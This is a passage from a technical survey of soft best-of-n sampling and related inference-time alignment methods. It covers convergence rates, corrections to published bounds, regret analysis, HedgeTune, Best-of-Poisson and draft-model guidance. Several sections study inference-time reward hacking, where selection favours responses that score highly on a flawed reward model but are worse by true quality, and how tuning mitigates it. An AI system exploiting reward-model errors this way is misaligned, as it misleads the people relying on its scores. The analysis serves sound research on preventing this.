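Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also claim that the 1/n rate is sharp, meaning that in general the KL divergence falls no faster than 1/n. A small example contradicts this claim. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1, and β = 1. The tilted policy returns the reward-1 response with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

With two draws, the batch contains only the better response a quarter of the time and both responses half of the time. The sampler picks the better response from a mixed batch with probability 0.731, so it returns the better response with overall probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.616. The same method gives the other rows.

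| n | Chance of reward 1 | Total variation distance | KL(tilted, soft), nats | Bound log(1 + V/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.0296 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.053 | 0.0066 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.719 | 0.012 | 0.00035 | 0.013 |

Each doubling of n roughly halves the bound and the total variation distance, but it divides the KL divergence by about four.

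An expansion for large n shows that this holds for any fixed β and any finite set of responses. The quantity S is close to 1, with a variance of about V/n. Using 1/S ≈ 1 − (S − 1) + (S − 1)² and taking averages,

π_n(y) / π_β(y) ≈ 1 − (ω(y) − 1)/n + V/n = 1 + (1 + V − ω(y))/n,

with a remaining error of order 1/n². The relative error for each response is therefore of order 1/n, and so is the total variation distance:

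TV ≈ E_{π_β}|ω − 1 − V| / (2n).

The KL divergence falls faster because the relative errors cancel on average. Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so the relative errors average to zero under the tilted policy, and the first term that survives is the average of their squares:

KL(π_β, π_n) ≈ Var_{π_β}(ω) / (2n²).

In the two-response example this is 0.084/n², which gives 0.00033 at n = 16, close to the exact value of 0.00035. The only exception is when all rewards are equal, because then there is no error at any n.

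The argument for sharpness rests on a two-response example and a theorem, and both contain a mistake. In the example, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues drop the term V/n from the expansion because they overlook a factor of n in front and treat the term as order 1/n². Without this term, the probabilities add up to about 1 − V/n instead of 1, and the missing V/n equals the KL divergence they report.

The theorem states that the total variation distance is at least a constant divided by √(n − 1). Its proof arrives at the conclusion that soft best-of-n gives every response less than its tilted probability, which is impossible when both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Their own inequality for π_n(y) rules the theorem out. Adding up the largest possible shortfalls gives

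TV ≤ E_{π_β}[ max(ω − 1, 0) / (n + ω − 1) ],

which is at most a constant divided by n.

Work on resampling supports the faster rate. In *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) prove that the bias of self-normalised importance sampling, which divides by the total weight, is of exact order 1/n under conditions that any bounded reward satisfies. When this method is used to estimate the probability of a set of responses, the average estimate equals the probability that soft best-of-n returns a response from that set. The bias is therefore the sampler's error on that set, and their formula for it matches the expansion above. They also restate an earlier result by Agapiou and colleagues that this error is at most 12(1 + V)/n for every n, provided only that V is finite.

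The upper bound log(1 + V/n) remains valid, since a divergence of order 1/n² easily satisfies it. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, still cite the 1/n rate, which is correct as an upper limit. But using the bound to choose n can lead to far more draws than necessary. In the toy model at β = 0.25, the bound requires 482 draws to bring the KL divergence down to 0.01 nats, when 40 are enough.

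The bound on average reward, by contrast, has the right rate. The expansion gives a reward gap of about Cov_{π_β}(r, ω)/n, where the covariance is positive because ω rises with r. Doubling the number of draws therefore only halves the gap.

### Better uses of the same draws

The error of order 1/n has a known form, so one can correct for it. Skare, Bølviken and Holden (2003), in *Improved sampling-importance resampling and reduced bias importance sampling*, adjust the selection probabilities slightly and show that the output then converges faster.

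One adjustment with this effect is to divide each response's weight by the total weight of the other responses in the batch, then select in proportion to the results. This needs no extra draws or scores. To first order, it multiplies a response's selection probability by 1 + (ω − 1 − V)/n, which cancels the error in the expansion. In the two-response example with n = 4, it raises the chance of reward 1 from 0.678 to 0.733, close to the target of 0.731.

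A second alternative goes through the batch in order. It starts with the first response, switches to each later response with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_held)/β)), and returns the one it holds at the end. This is the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, called "independent" because the new draws do not depend on the response held. A language model can therefore still generate the whole batch in parallel.

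Malefaki and Iliopoulos quote a bound by Mengersen and Tweedie for this Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Applied here, it means that the total variation distance from the tilted policy is at most (1 − a)^t after t replacement steps, which is also the probability that exact rejection sampling accepts none of its first t draws. The error therefore falls exponentially in the number of draws, rather than as 1/n as in soft best-of-n. Unlike exact rejection sampling, Metropolis–Hastings does not need r_max.

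Here are the total variation distances from the tilted policy in the toy model at β = 0.25.

| Rule for choosing from the batch | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | 0.234 | 0.026 |
| Soft best-of-n with adjusted weights | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.196 | 0.00003 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns, as the results of Skare, Bølviken and Holden suggest they should. They found that Metropolis–Hastings converges faster in the long run but that their adjusted sampler is better with few draws. Deligiannidis and colleagues note that importance sampling has the smaller variance in the long run for estimating an average, while their comparison of biases favours Metropolis–Hastings. Bias is the relevant measure for a sampler that returns one response, because it measures how far the output distribution is from the target.

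Neither alternative can return a response that is not in the batch. Ten draws miss response C about 60% of the time, so no selection rule can return it with probability above 0.401, and the distance from the tilted policy is at least 0.127. Most of the error at n = 10 would therefore remain even with a better rule.

### The cost of long responses

The number of draws needed grows quickly with the length of the response. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues study this growth in an additive-reward model, where a response consists of m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution and each token has its own reward. They average the token rewards, while the formulas here sum them, which only rescales β by a factor of m.

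With a summed reward, exp(r/β) is a product of one factor per token, so the tilted policy tilts each token separately. Let V_1 be the value of V for a single token. Because the tokens are independent, 1 + V for the whole response is (1 + V_1)^m, and the first KL bound becomes

KL(π_β, π_n) ≤ log( 1 + ((1 + V_1)^m − 1)/n ).

About (1 + V_1)^m / ε draws are therefore enough for an error of ε, a number that grows exponentially with length.

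A lower bound shows that exponential growth is unavoidable. Like any rule that returns one of n draws, soft best-of-n has a density ratio to the base policy of at most n, so

KL(π_β, π_n) ≥ KL(π_β, π) − log n.

The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy is m times its value K_1 for one token, so n must be at least exp(m K_1 − ε).

The bound that Mayrink Verdun and colleagues print for this model has V_1^m where it should have (1 + V_1)^m − 1. The printed bound fails even at n = 1, where soft best-of-n is the base policy. For ten tokens of the two-response kind, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy is 1.11 nats, but the printed bound is 0.0000002. For β above about 1.24 and token rewards between 0 and 1, the sample size they derive from it would shrink as responses got longer. Their conclusion that the required sample size grows exponentially is still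 right, because the lower bound does not depend on this step.

In the earlier coin example, with 100 tosses and a target of 70% heads, V_1 = 0.16 and K_1 = 0.082. By the lower bound, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats requires at least 3,700 sequences. By the upper bound, about 280 million are enough.

Total variation distance gives a narrower estimate. About 4 million sequences are enough to bring soft best-of-n within 0.05 of the target, by the bound from the previous subsections. No rule that returns one of its draws can get that close with fewer than about 900,000. Soft best-of-n therefore needs at most about five times as many sequences as the best such rule, and the large number of sequences is mostly due to choosing among whole sequences.

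Best-of-n has the same difficulty because long sequences tend to have average token rewards close to the mean. For token rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sequence of m tokens beats the mean by δ per token to exp(−2mδ²), so the number of draws needed for a fixed gain per token also grows exponentially with m. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give 75 or more heads about once in 3.5 million attempts. Tossing twice for each position and keeping a head whenever one appears gives 75 heads on average from 200 tosses.

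Soft best-of-n can also select token by token. The sampler draws n candidates for one token, picks one by the softmax rule and moves on to the next token. Over m tokens, the total KL divergence is m times the divergence for one token, so keeping the total within ε allows each token ε/m. The first KL bound guarantees this with n = m V_1/ε candidates per token, so n grows only linearly with m.

The true 1/n² rate makes the saving much larger. In the coin example with ε = 0.01 nats, the first bound gives 1,600 tosses per position, but about 27 are enough. The number needed per position grows with the square root of the sequence length rather than linearly. Exact rejection sampling of single tosses needs even fewer tosses, about 140 for the whole sequence, because the best score for one toss is known and occurs often.

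Selecting token by token requires a reward for every candidate token. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out that this can be prohibitive with a large reward model. Selecting in short blocks is a compromise. With blocks of ten tosses, about 120 candidates per block are enough to keep the total error the same.

| Unit of selection | Candidates per unit | Total tosses | Reward evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
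| One toss | 27 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Ten tosses | 120 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| All 100 tosses | 3,700 to 280 million | 370,000 to 28 billion | 3,700 to 280 million |

Sampling in blocks of ten takes more tosses than sampling one toss at a time, but fewer than half as many reward evaluations. The best block length depends on whether generating text or scoring it takes more compute.

Neither of the model's assumptions holds for real text, because later tokens depend on earlier ones and a reward model usually scores the whole response rather than adding up scores for its tokens. A sampler that selects by the score of unfinished text therefore has the same problem as CARDS. It can converge quickly as n grows, but to a distribution other than the tilted policy.

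## Distance from the base policy and errors in the reward model, 2025 to 2026

Soft best-of-n can closely approximate the tilted policy and still return poor responses if the reward model is wrong. The potential harm from reward errors depends on how far the sampler moves from the base policy. Aminian and colleagues bounded that distance for soft best-of-n, and several groups have studied when random selection protects against these errors.

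### How far soft best-of-n can move

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the output distribution of soft best-of-n by the base policy gives the density ratio

π_n(y) / π(y) = E[ n / ( 1 + Σ exp((r(Y_i) − r(y))/β) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 draws. No reward difference is below −1, so each term in the sum is at least exp(−1/β). The density ratio is therefore at most n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/β)). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, which gives the bound of Aminian and colleagues:

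KL(π_n, π) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/β)) ).

As β goes to infinity, the bound falls to zero and the sampler becomes the base policy. As β goes to zero, the bound rises to log n, which is (n − 1)/n more than the usual formula for best-of-n. If β is fixed and n goes to infinity, the bound approaches 1/β.

Between these extremes the bound is loose, because it assumes that the returned response scores 1 and every other draw scores 0. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, the bound at β = 1 and n = 4 is 0.643 nats, but soft best-of-4 is only 0.065 nats from the base policy. Ordinary best-of-4 is 0.459 nats away.

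The tilted policy provides a tighter limit. Compared with the tilted policy, soft best-of-n puts too little probability on high-scoring responses, so any quantity that rises with the reward has a higher average under the tilted policy. The log density ratio of soft best-of-n is such a quantity. Hence

KL(π_n, π) ≤ E_{π_β}[ log(π_n/π) ] = KL(π_β, π) − KL(π_β, π_n) ≤ KL(π_β, π).

Soft best-of-n is therefore never further from the base policy than the tilted policy is at the same β. In the two-response example, the distance is at most 0.111 nats for every n, while the bound of Aminian and colleagues rises towards 1.

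### What extra draws change

The difference between the two samplers grows with n. This table gives their KL divergences from the base policy, in nats, when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

| n | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n, β = 0.1 | Bound for soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.28 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.30 | 6.86 |
| n → ∞ | no limit | 1.30 | 10 |

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest reward, so the reward needed to be selected tends to rise with each extra draw. In soft best-of-n, the odds of selecting one response over another in the same batch depend only on their rewards and β. Extra draws add good and bad candidates in the base policy's proportions. Once the batch reflects those proportions well, drawing more barely changes the distribution of the selected response.

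Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β, which also makes more combinations of reward and KL divergence possible. Best-of-n can change the KL divergence only in steps. With continuous rewards, it goes from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.193 nats at n = 2, while soft best-of-n can reach any value in between by changing β.

Soft best-of-n can get a similar reward to best-of-n while staying closer to the base policy. In the three-response toy model, soft best-of-10 at β = 0.25 has an average reward of 0.286 and is 0.333 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n first exceeds that reward at n = 6, where it is 0.756 nats away. The soft version uses more compute because it takes ten draws instead of six.

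### Why distance matters when the reward is wrong

The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people care about. Reward hacking means choosing responses that score highly but are not better by the true reward. More draws make it worse, because they give the sampler more chances to find a response whose score is too high.

Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the base policy is useless but gets the top score of 1 because of an error in the reward model, and no other response scores as high. Best-of-10,000 returns a useless response 63% of the time. At β = 0.25, soft best-of-n can make no response more than exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it returns a useless one at most 0.55% of the time, however many responses it draws. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer gives any guarantee.

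The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee for the average. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that its average under any policy differs from its average under the base policy by at most √(KL/2). Aminian and colleagues use this inequality to limit the gain in reward, but it limits losses equally. With uniform scores and β = 0.5, the tilted policy is 0.152 nats from the base policy. Soft best-of-n can therefore lose at most 0.28 of true reward on average, even if the scores are completely wrong. Best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20, where the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

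### The regret bound and its terms

Guarantees of this kind do not account for any useful information in the scores. Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the highest possible average true reward minus the sampler's average true reward.

The first version of the analysis, from July 2025, assumed only that rewards were bounded. The published version replaces each reward with its percentile among base-policy responses, so both the true and the proxy reward are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average true reward is therefore the win rate against the base policy, and a reward model that ranks every response correctly has no error, whatever the scale of its scores.

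With β as the temperature, the bound is

regret ≤ √ε × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2 √( ½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n) ) + β log C_true.

The quantity ε measures the reward model's error:

ε = β log E_π[ exp((r_true − r_proxy)²/β) ].

This is close to the mean squared error under the base policy at high temperatures and approaches the largest squared error on any response at low temperatures.

C_true and C_proxy measure coverage, or how rarely the base policy produces the highest-reward responses. C_true is 1 divided by the total base probability of the responses with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same quantity for the responses the reward model scores highest. Poor coverage makes reward-model errors more harmful, because a sampler that concentrates on rare responses also concentrates on any errors the reward model makes on them.

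The term with n accounts for using a finite batch. It comes from the earlier bound on the distance between soft best-of-n and the tilted policy, and it vanishes as n grows. The last term, β log C_true, accounts for the softness of the tilted policy, which sometimes returns responses that are not the best even with perfect scores and unlimited draws.

For best-of-n, the softness term disappears, but ε takes its largest value, the worst squared error on any response. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the softness term but increases ε. Aminian and colleagues derive a condition under which soft best-of-n has a smaller bound than best-of-n at some temperature, and conclude that it can do better when the reward model is poor.

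### What comparing the bounds can prove

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller regret, because either method's regret may be far below its bound. In a numerical example from Aminian and colleagues, rewards are 0 or 1, the base policy gives the top responses under either reward a probability of 5%, n is 256, and the reward model is wrong about 5% of responses. The bound is 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at its best temperature, β ≈ 0.53. Regret can never exceed 1 here, so both bounds hold trivially.

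The actual regrets are in the opposite order. If the true reward and the reward model each mark 5% of responses as good, and their labels differ on 5% of all responses, then half of the responses the reward model marks as good are truly good. Best-of-256 almost always returns a response the reward model marks as good, so its regret is 0.50. Soft best-of-256 at β = 0.53 returns one only about a quarter of the time, and its regret is 0.85.

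Which bound is smaller also depends on an avoidable step in the proof. The proof first reaches the mean squared error, then replaces it with ε, which is at least as large. Without this replacement, both methods have the same error term. The best-of-n bound in the example then drops to 2.4, and it is always below the soft best-of-n bound by exactly β log C_true.

If the reward model ranks responses perfectly, best-of-n returns the best response in every batch, and softening can only lower the true reward. Aminian and colleagues prove a lower bound on this loss. Let p be the base policy's probability of a best response and γ the gap in true reward between the best and second-best responses. With perfect scores, their bound implies that the regret of soft best-of-n stays above γ(1 − p) exp(−1/β) for every n, while the regret of best-of-n goes to zero as n grows.

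When the reward model makes errors, whether lowering the temperature β helps depends on how those errors are distributed over the reward scale. As 1/β increases, the tilted policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. Lowering the temperature therefore helps as long as higher scores still go with higher quality among the responses the policy returns. It does harm once the covariance turns negative, which happens if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them. Random errors spread evenly over all scores make the reward model less useful, but they do not by themselves make softening better.

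### An experiment with strong and weak reward models

Aminian and colleagues tested both methods on OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, with prompts from Attaq, a dataset of questions designed to draw out harmful answers. They varied n from 1 to 256 and chose among the responses with either ArmoRM, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, or Beaver, a weaker one with 7 billion. As the true reward, they used GPT-4o's ratings of the chosen responses' harmlessness, rescaled from 0–2 to 0–1.

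With ArmoRM, the harmlessness scores lie roughly between 0.50 and 0.85, and a larger n helps. With Beaver, the weaker reward model, they lie roughly between 0.48 and 0.52, and best-of-n gets worse when n is large. Some temperatures avoid much of this decline, but the whole range of Beaver scores is only about 0.04, or 0.08 points on the judge's original scale. The two halves of the experiment differ mainly in the quality of the reward model, which matters far more than the selection rule.

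Results with a third reward model, a 13-billion-parameter one from the Tulu project, are similar to those with Beaver, with scores between about 0.50 and 0.58. That test used temperatures from 1 to 10, which only slightly favor high-reward responses when rewards are percentiles. The tilted policy's average percentile is 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, compared with 0.50 for the base policy. Sampling at these temperatures avoided reward hacking mostly because it made so little use of the reward model.

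The design has other weaknesses. Aminian and colleagues chose the temperatures by grid search and do not show that a temperature chosen on some prompts works on others. They calculated each response's percentile from 256 responses to the same prompt, so even runs with a small n needed 256 draws. The instructions to GPT-4o defined ratings of 0, 1 and 2 but then gave the answer options as "1, 2, or 3", which may have added noise. As a language model itself, the judge may share some of the reward models' errors. In the same setting, the chi-square method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* performed about as well as soft best-of-n but needed more computation and tuning.

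### Choosing n or the temperature from true scores

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as one of calibration. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from human raters or from a judge too expensive to use on every response.

1. Replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the sampled responses.
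2. Estimate the average true reward at each percentile.
3. Find the setting at which the sampler's average true reward stops rising.

In best-of-n, the selected response's percentile u has density n·u^(n−1), so the derivative of the average true reward with respect to n is E[r_true(u) × (1/n + log u)]. HedgeTune searches for the n at which this derivative is zero and rounds it to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, it fixes n and searches for the temperature at which the within-batch covariance between percentile and true reward, averaged over batches, is zero.

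Suppose, for example, that the average true reward at percentile u is u − u^20, which rises to 0.81 at the 85th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. Best-of-n has an average true reward of n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20).

| Sampler | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.452 |
| Best-of-4 or best-of-5 | 0.633 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.157 |
| Soft best-of-100, β ≈ 0.18 | about 0.61 |

With 100 draws, tuning the temperature prevents nearly all the damage, but reducing n to 4 or 5 does slightly better with a twentieth of the compute. Softening is therefore most useful when n is fixed for some other reason or the draws have already been made. An experiment that compares a tuned temperature only with best-of-n at a large fixed n will exaggerate the benefit of tuning.

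Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that explains why the true reward so often rises and then falls during reward hacking. They claim that for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, whatever the true reward is.

The claim is too general. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward are good, those above the 99.9th are good, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good response with probability 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. This probability is 0.607 at n = 3, 0.053 at n = 45 and 0.993 at n = 5,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

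A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises, then the average true reward changes direction at most once as n rises. This covers the common case in which the reward model is reliable except at the top. If the true reward changes direction more than once, HedgeTune's search may stop at a local peak or even a low point.

### Best-of-Poisson

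Khalaf and colleagues point out that soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, and propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result as n, so it samples μ + 1 responses on average.

To find its distribution, note that the returned response lies below percentile u only if every draw does. The one guaranteed draw does so with probability u. The chance that all the others do is the average of u^K over a Poisson number K, which is exp(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density

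(1 + μu) exp(−μ(1 − u)).

Apart from the slowly varying factor 1 + μu, the Best-of-Poisson density at percentile u has the exponential shape of a policy tilted by percentile. Khalaf and colleagues find that when the two policies have the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 nats larger than the tilted policy's.

Ordinary best-of-n is already close to the tilted policy in this comparison, with an excess of at most 0.023 nats, reached at n = 3. Best-of-Poisson's more practical advantage is that μ can take any value, while n has to be a whole number.

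Exact rejection sampling is also competitive here, because the highest percentile is known to be 1 and responses near it are common. At β = 0.1, it takes 10 draws on average and has no error, while the matching Best-of-Poisson sampler takes 9.9. However, exact sampling requires each response's percentile, while Best-of-Poisson requires only the ranking within its batch. Best-of-Poisson can also generate the whole batch in parallel, because it sets the number of draws in advance.

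Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson depends only on ranks, so it approximates the policy tilted by percentile and not the one tilted by the original reward.

### What the tuning experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues first created reward hacking artificially. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and used a reward model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy for most responses, but made it fall as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring ones. Even when the two rewards differed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The construction guarantees that best-of-n fails at large enough n, so the test measures how much tuning helps when hacking occurs, but not how often hacking occurs.

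A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, all from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. The proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters, and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons that AlpacaRM had labelled. In some runs, Khalaf and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

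In runs where hacking occurred, tuning n in best-of-n, μ in Best-of-Poisson or the temperature in soft best-of-n prevented the decline in true reward. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was the base policy. The "true" reward in these runs came from another reward model, and the proxies were far smaller than those developers normally use, so the frequency of hacking here is weak evidence about larger systems.

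### Later tests, 2026

No direct replication of either set of experiments has appeared, but three papers from 2026 test the same ideas in other settings.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune as a baseline for its own method, which avoids responses that people are likely to disagree about. All methods chose from the same fixed pool of candidates. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, human raters gave Best-of-Poisson an average score of 7.79, compared with 7.56 for choosing the candidate with the highest reward. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its average score from the reward model was lower, at 4.18 compared with 4.53. This is the pattern one would expect if hedging prevents reward hacking.

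But human raters also rated every other selection method that Zou and colleagues tried higher than the highest-reward choice, with averages from 7.71 to 8.08. One of these methods, which uses the reward to guide generation, also had higher reward-model scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence for moving away from plain best-of-n than for Best-of-Poisson in particular.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune to several scores. They use 200 questions with known answers to fit a weight for each score, including the base model's log-probability. One test used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When that accuracy was 40% or lower, roughly the level of guessing, a restricted version equivalent to HedgeTune gave the reward model no weight and used the base model alone. The full version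 could give the reward model a negative weight, which made it useful even when it was reliably wrong.

Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that soft selection is less accurate than hard selection once the scores are good. Both methods can use the same fitted weights, and hard selection always picks the answer with the highest weighted score. These are the average accuracies for 20 to 200 draws.

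| Model that generates the answers | Single answer | Soft selection | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Hard selection did better than soft selection for all four models, even though Wang and colleagues had fitted the weights to maximise the accuracy of soft selection. When the combined score predicts well which answer is correct, randomly choosing a lower-scoring answer mostly adds mistakes.

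The closest test of soft best-of-n itself comes from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a model that turns camera images and instructions into short sequences of robot movements. At each step, the robot samples several sequences, scores them in a physics simulator and carries out the chosen one. Khattar and colleagues introduced errors into the simulator but left the environment where the robot acted unchanged, then measured how often the robot completed 60 tasks without breaking a safety rule.

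When the object positions were noisy, the simulator failed to predict a violation in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The selection rule used for these counts considered only candidates predicted to be safe, so a stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have helped. Soft selection recovered some of the losses.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion: best-of-75 | Safe completion: soft best-of-75 | Violations: best-of-75 | Violations: soft best-of-75 |
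|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. The soft results are for the most favourable temperatures, which differ between rows, and no single temperature was best on both measures for every kind of error. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes. The standard error for safe completion is about 2 points, so even the largest gain could be partly due to chance. Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest.

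Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator completed 49.8% of episodes safely, less than soft selection achieved with either of the faulty arms. Correcting overestimated scores can't account for that difference, which complicates their explanation. A more likely reason is that the score covers only the next five control steps, so even without prediction errors it is an imperfect guide to finishing the task, and always choosing the highest-scoring candidate may be a mistake.

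These tests all measure an average of true reward, accuracy or completed tasks. Sriraman and Block instead judge methods by win rate, and prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by that standard. Best-of-n itself is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably eliminates the hacking while keeping the best possible statistical performance.

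## Draft models and adaptive numbers of draws, 2025 to 2026

Soft best-of-n generates n responses with the full-size model for every prompt. Using a smaller model to generate the candidates, or stopping once a good response appears, can reduce the computation. Neither method requires evaluating incomplete responses.

### Correcting a smaller model's draws

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw the candidates from a small draft model and correct the rewards so that the large model's tilted policy remains the target. Write s(y) for the draft's probability of a response and π(y) for the large model's. The corrected reward is

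r̃(y) = r(y) + β log( π(y) / s(y) ).

Tilting the draft by this reward gives

s(y) exp(r̃(y)/β) = s(y) × [π(y)/s(y)] × exp(r(y)/β) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The draft's probability cancels, leaving the large model's unnormalised tilted policy. Soft best-of-n on the draft's responses, with r̃ in place of r, therefore approaches π_β as n grows.

The saving is possible because a model has to write tokens one after another but can compute the probability of every token in a finished text in a single pass.

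Suppose a draft for the three-response toy model assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 to A, B and C. These are the distributions at β = 0.25.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Draft | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| Draft tilted by the plain reward | 0.493 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| Draft tilted by the corrected reward | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.529 |

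The last row matches the large model's tilted policy.

Speculative decoding, the older use of draft models, does not use a reward. The draft model proposes several tokens, the large model checks them in one pass, and a random test based on the two models' probabilities determines which to keep. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, so the only gain is speed. One could generate all n candidates for soft best-of-n this way without changing its output distribution. Geuter and colleagues did not test that combination, because speculative decoding speeds up generation only a little, or even slows it down, when many responses are generated at once.

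### What the guarantee requires

The earlier bound on soft best-of-n, KL(π_β, output) ≤ log(1 + V/n), still holds when V measures the tilted policy against the draft:

V = Σ π_β(y)² / s(y) − 1.

For non-negative rewards, Z is at least 1, which leads to the guarantee that Geuter and colleagues prove. The KL divergence is at most ε whenever

n ≥ [ (1 + χ²) exp(2r_max/β) − 1 ] / ( exp(ε) − 1 ),

where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the draft. They also require coverage, meaning that the ratio π(y)/s(y) has a finite maximum. A draft that never writes some response would fail this condition, since no correction can bring back a response that never appears. Coverage holds when the draft samples from its full vocabulary and responses have a maximum length.

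A draft model can be close to the large model and still need many more draws. In the toy example χ² is only 0.05, but V rises from 4.8 to 13.2 because the draft generates C less than half as often as the large model. Keeping the bound log(1 + V/n) at the same value then requires 2.7 times as many draws, so the draft saves compute only if each of its draws, including the large model's check, uses less than 1/2.7 of the compute of a large-model draw.

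Geuter and colleagues estimate an average χ² of 1.48 for one pair of models in their experiments and 3.91 for the other, with occasional values above 100. Each estimate uses 64 draws from the draft model, so it can miss text that is likely under the large model but very unlikely under the draft model.

Geuter and colleagues ran the experiments at β = 0.05 with rewards between 0 and 1. At those settings, the theorem requires more than 10^18 draws to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats, but the experiments used at most 256. The theorem's bound is very loose here because it replaces Z with 1, its smallest possible value. If every candidate scored 1, the exponential factor would cancel and about 14 draws would be enough for the first pair. Geuter and colleagues advise against using the theorem to choose settings.

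### The fallback to the large model

The derivation applies to whole responses, but the experiments apply the method to one step of a mathematical solution at a time.

1. The draft writes n candidates for the next step.
2. A process reward model scores each one, and the two models' probabilities supply the correction.
3. Soft best-of-n selects a candidate by corrected reward.
4. If the corrected reward of that candidate is at least 0.5, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes n candidates of its own, and soft best-of-n selects one by plain reward.

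The correction can catch errors that the reward model misses. In one problem, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 instead of 5.4, and the reward model scored the step at 0.998. The corrected reward was 0.148, because the large model gave the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model did. The sampler rejected the step, and the large model then did the division correctly. The correction can also reject a correct step that the large model would have worded differently.

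The KL guarantee covers only the first three items. With the fallback, the output does not approach the tilted policy even with unlimited draws. Let q be the probability that a step drawn from the tilted policy falls below the threshold. In the limit, the full method multiplies the tilted probability of each step above the threshold by 1 + q and of each step below it by q. The total variation distance between the output distribution and the tilted policy is then q(1 − q), or 0.16 when q is 0.2.

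Geuter and colleagues also state that the full method's average true reward converges to the tilted policy's. Their proof only bounds how far this average can fall below the tilted policy's, and it assumes that steps above the threshold are better than average. If that assumption holds, the full method's average stays above the tilted policy's in the limit instead of converging to it.

Selecting each step by the score of a partial solution also changes the target, as it does in CARDS.

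### Accuracy and speed

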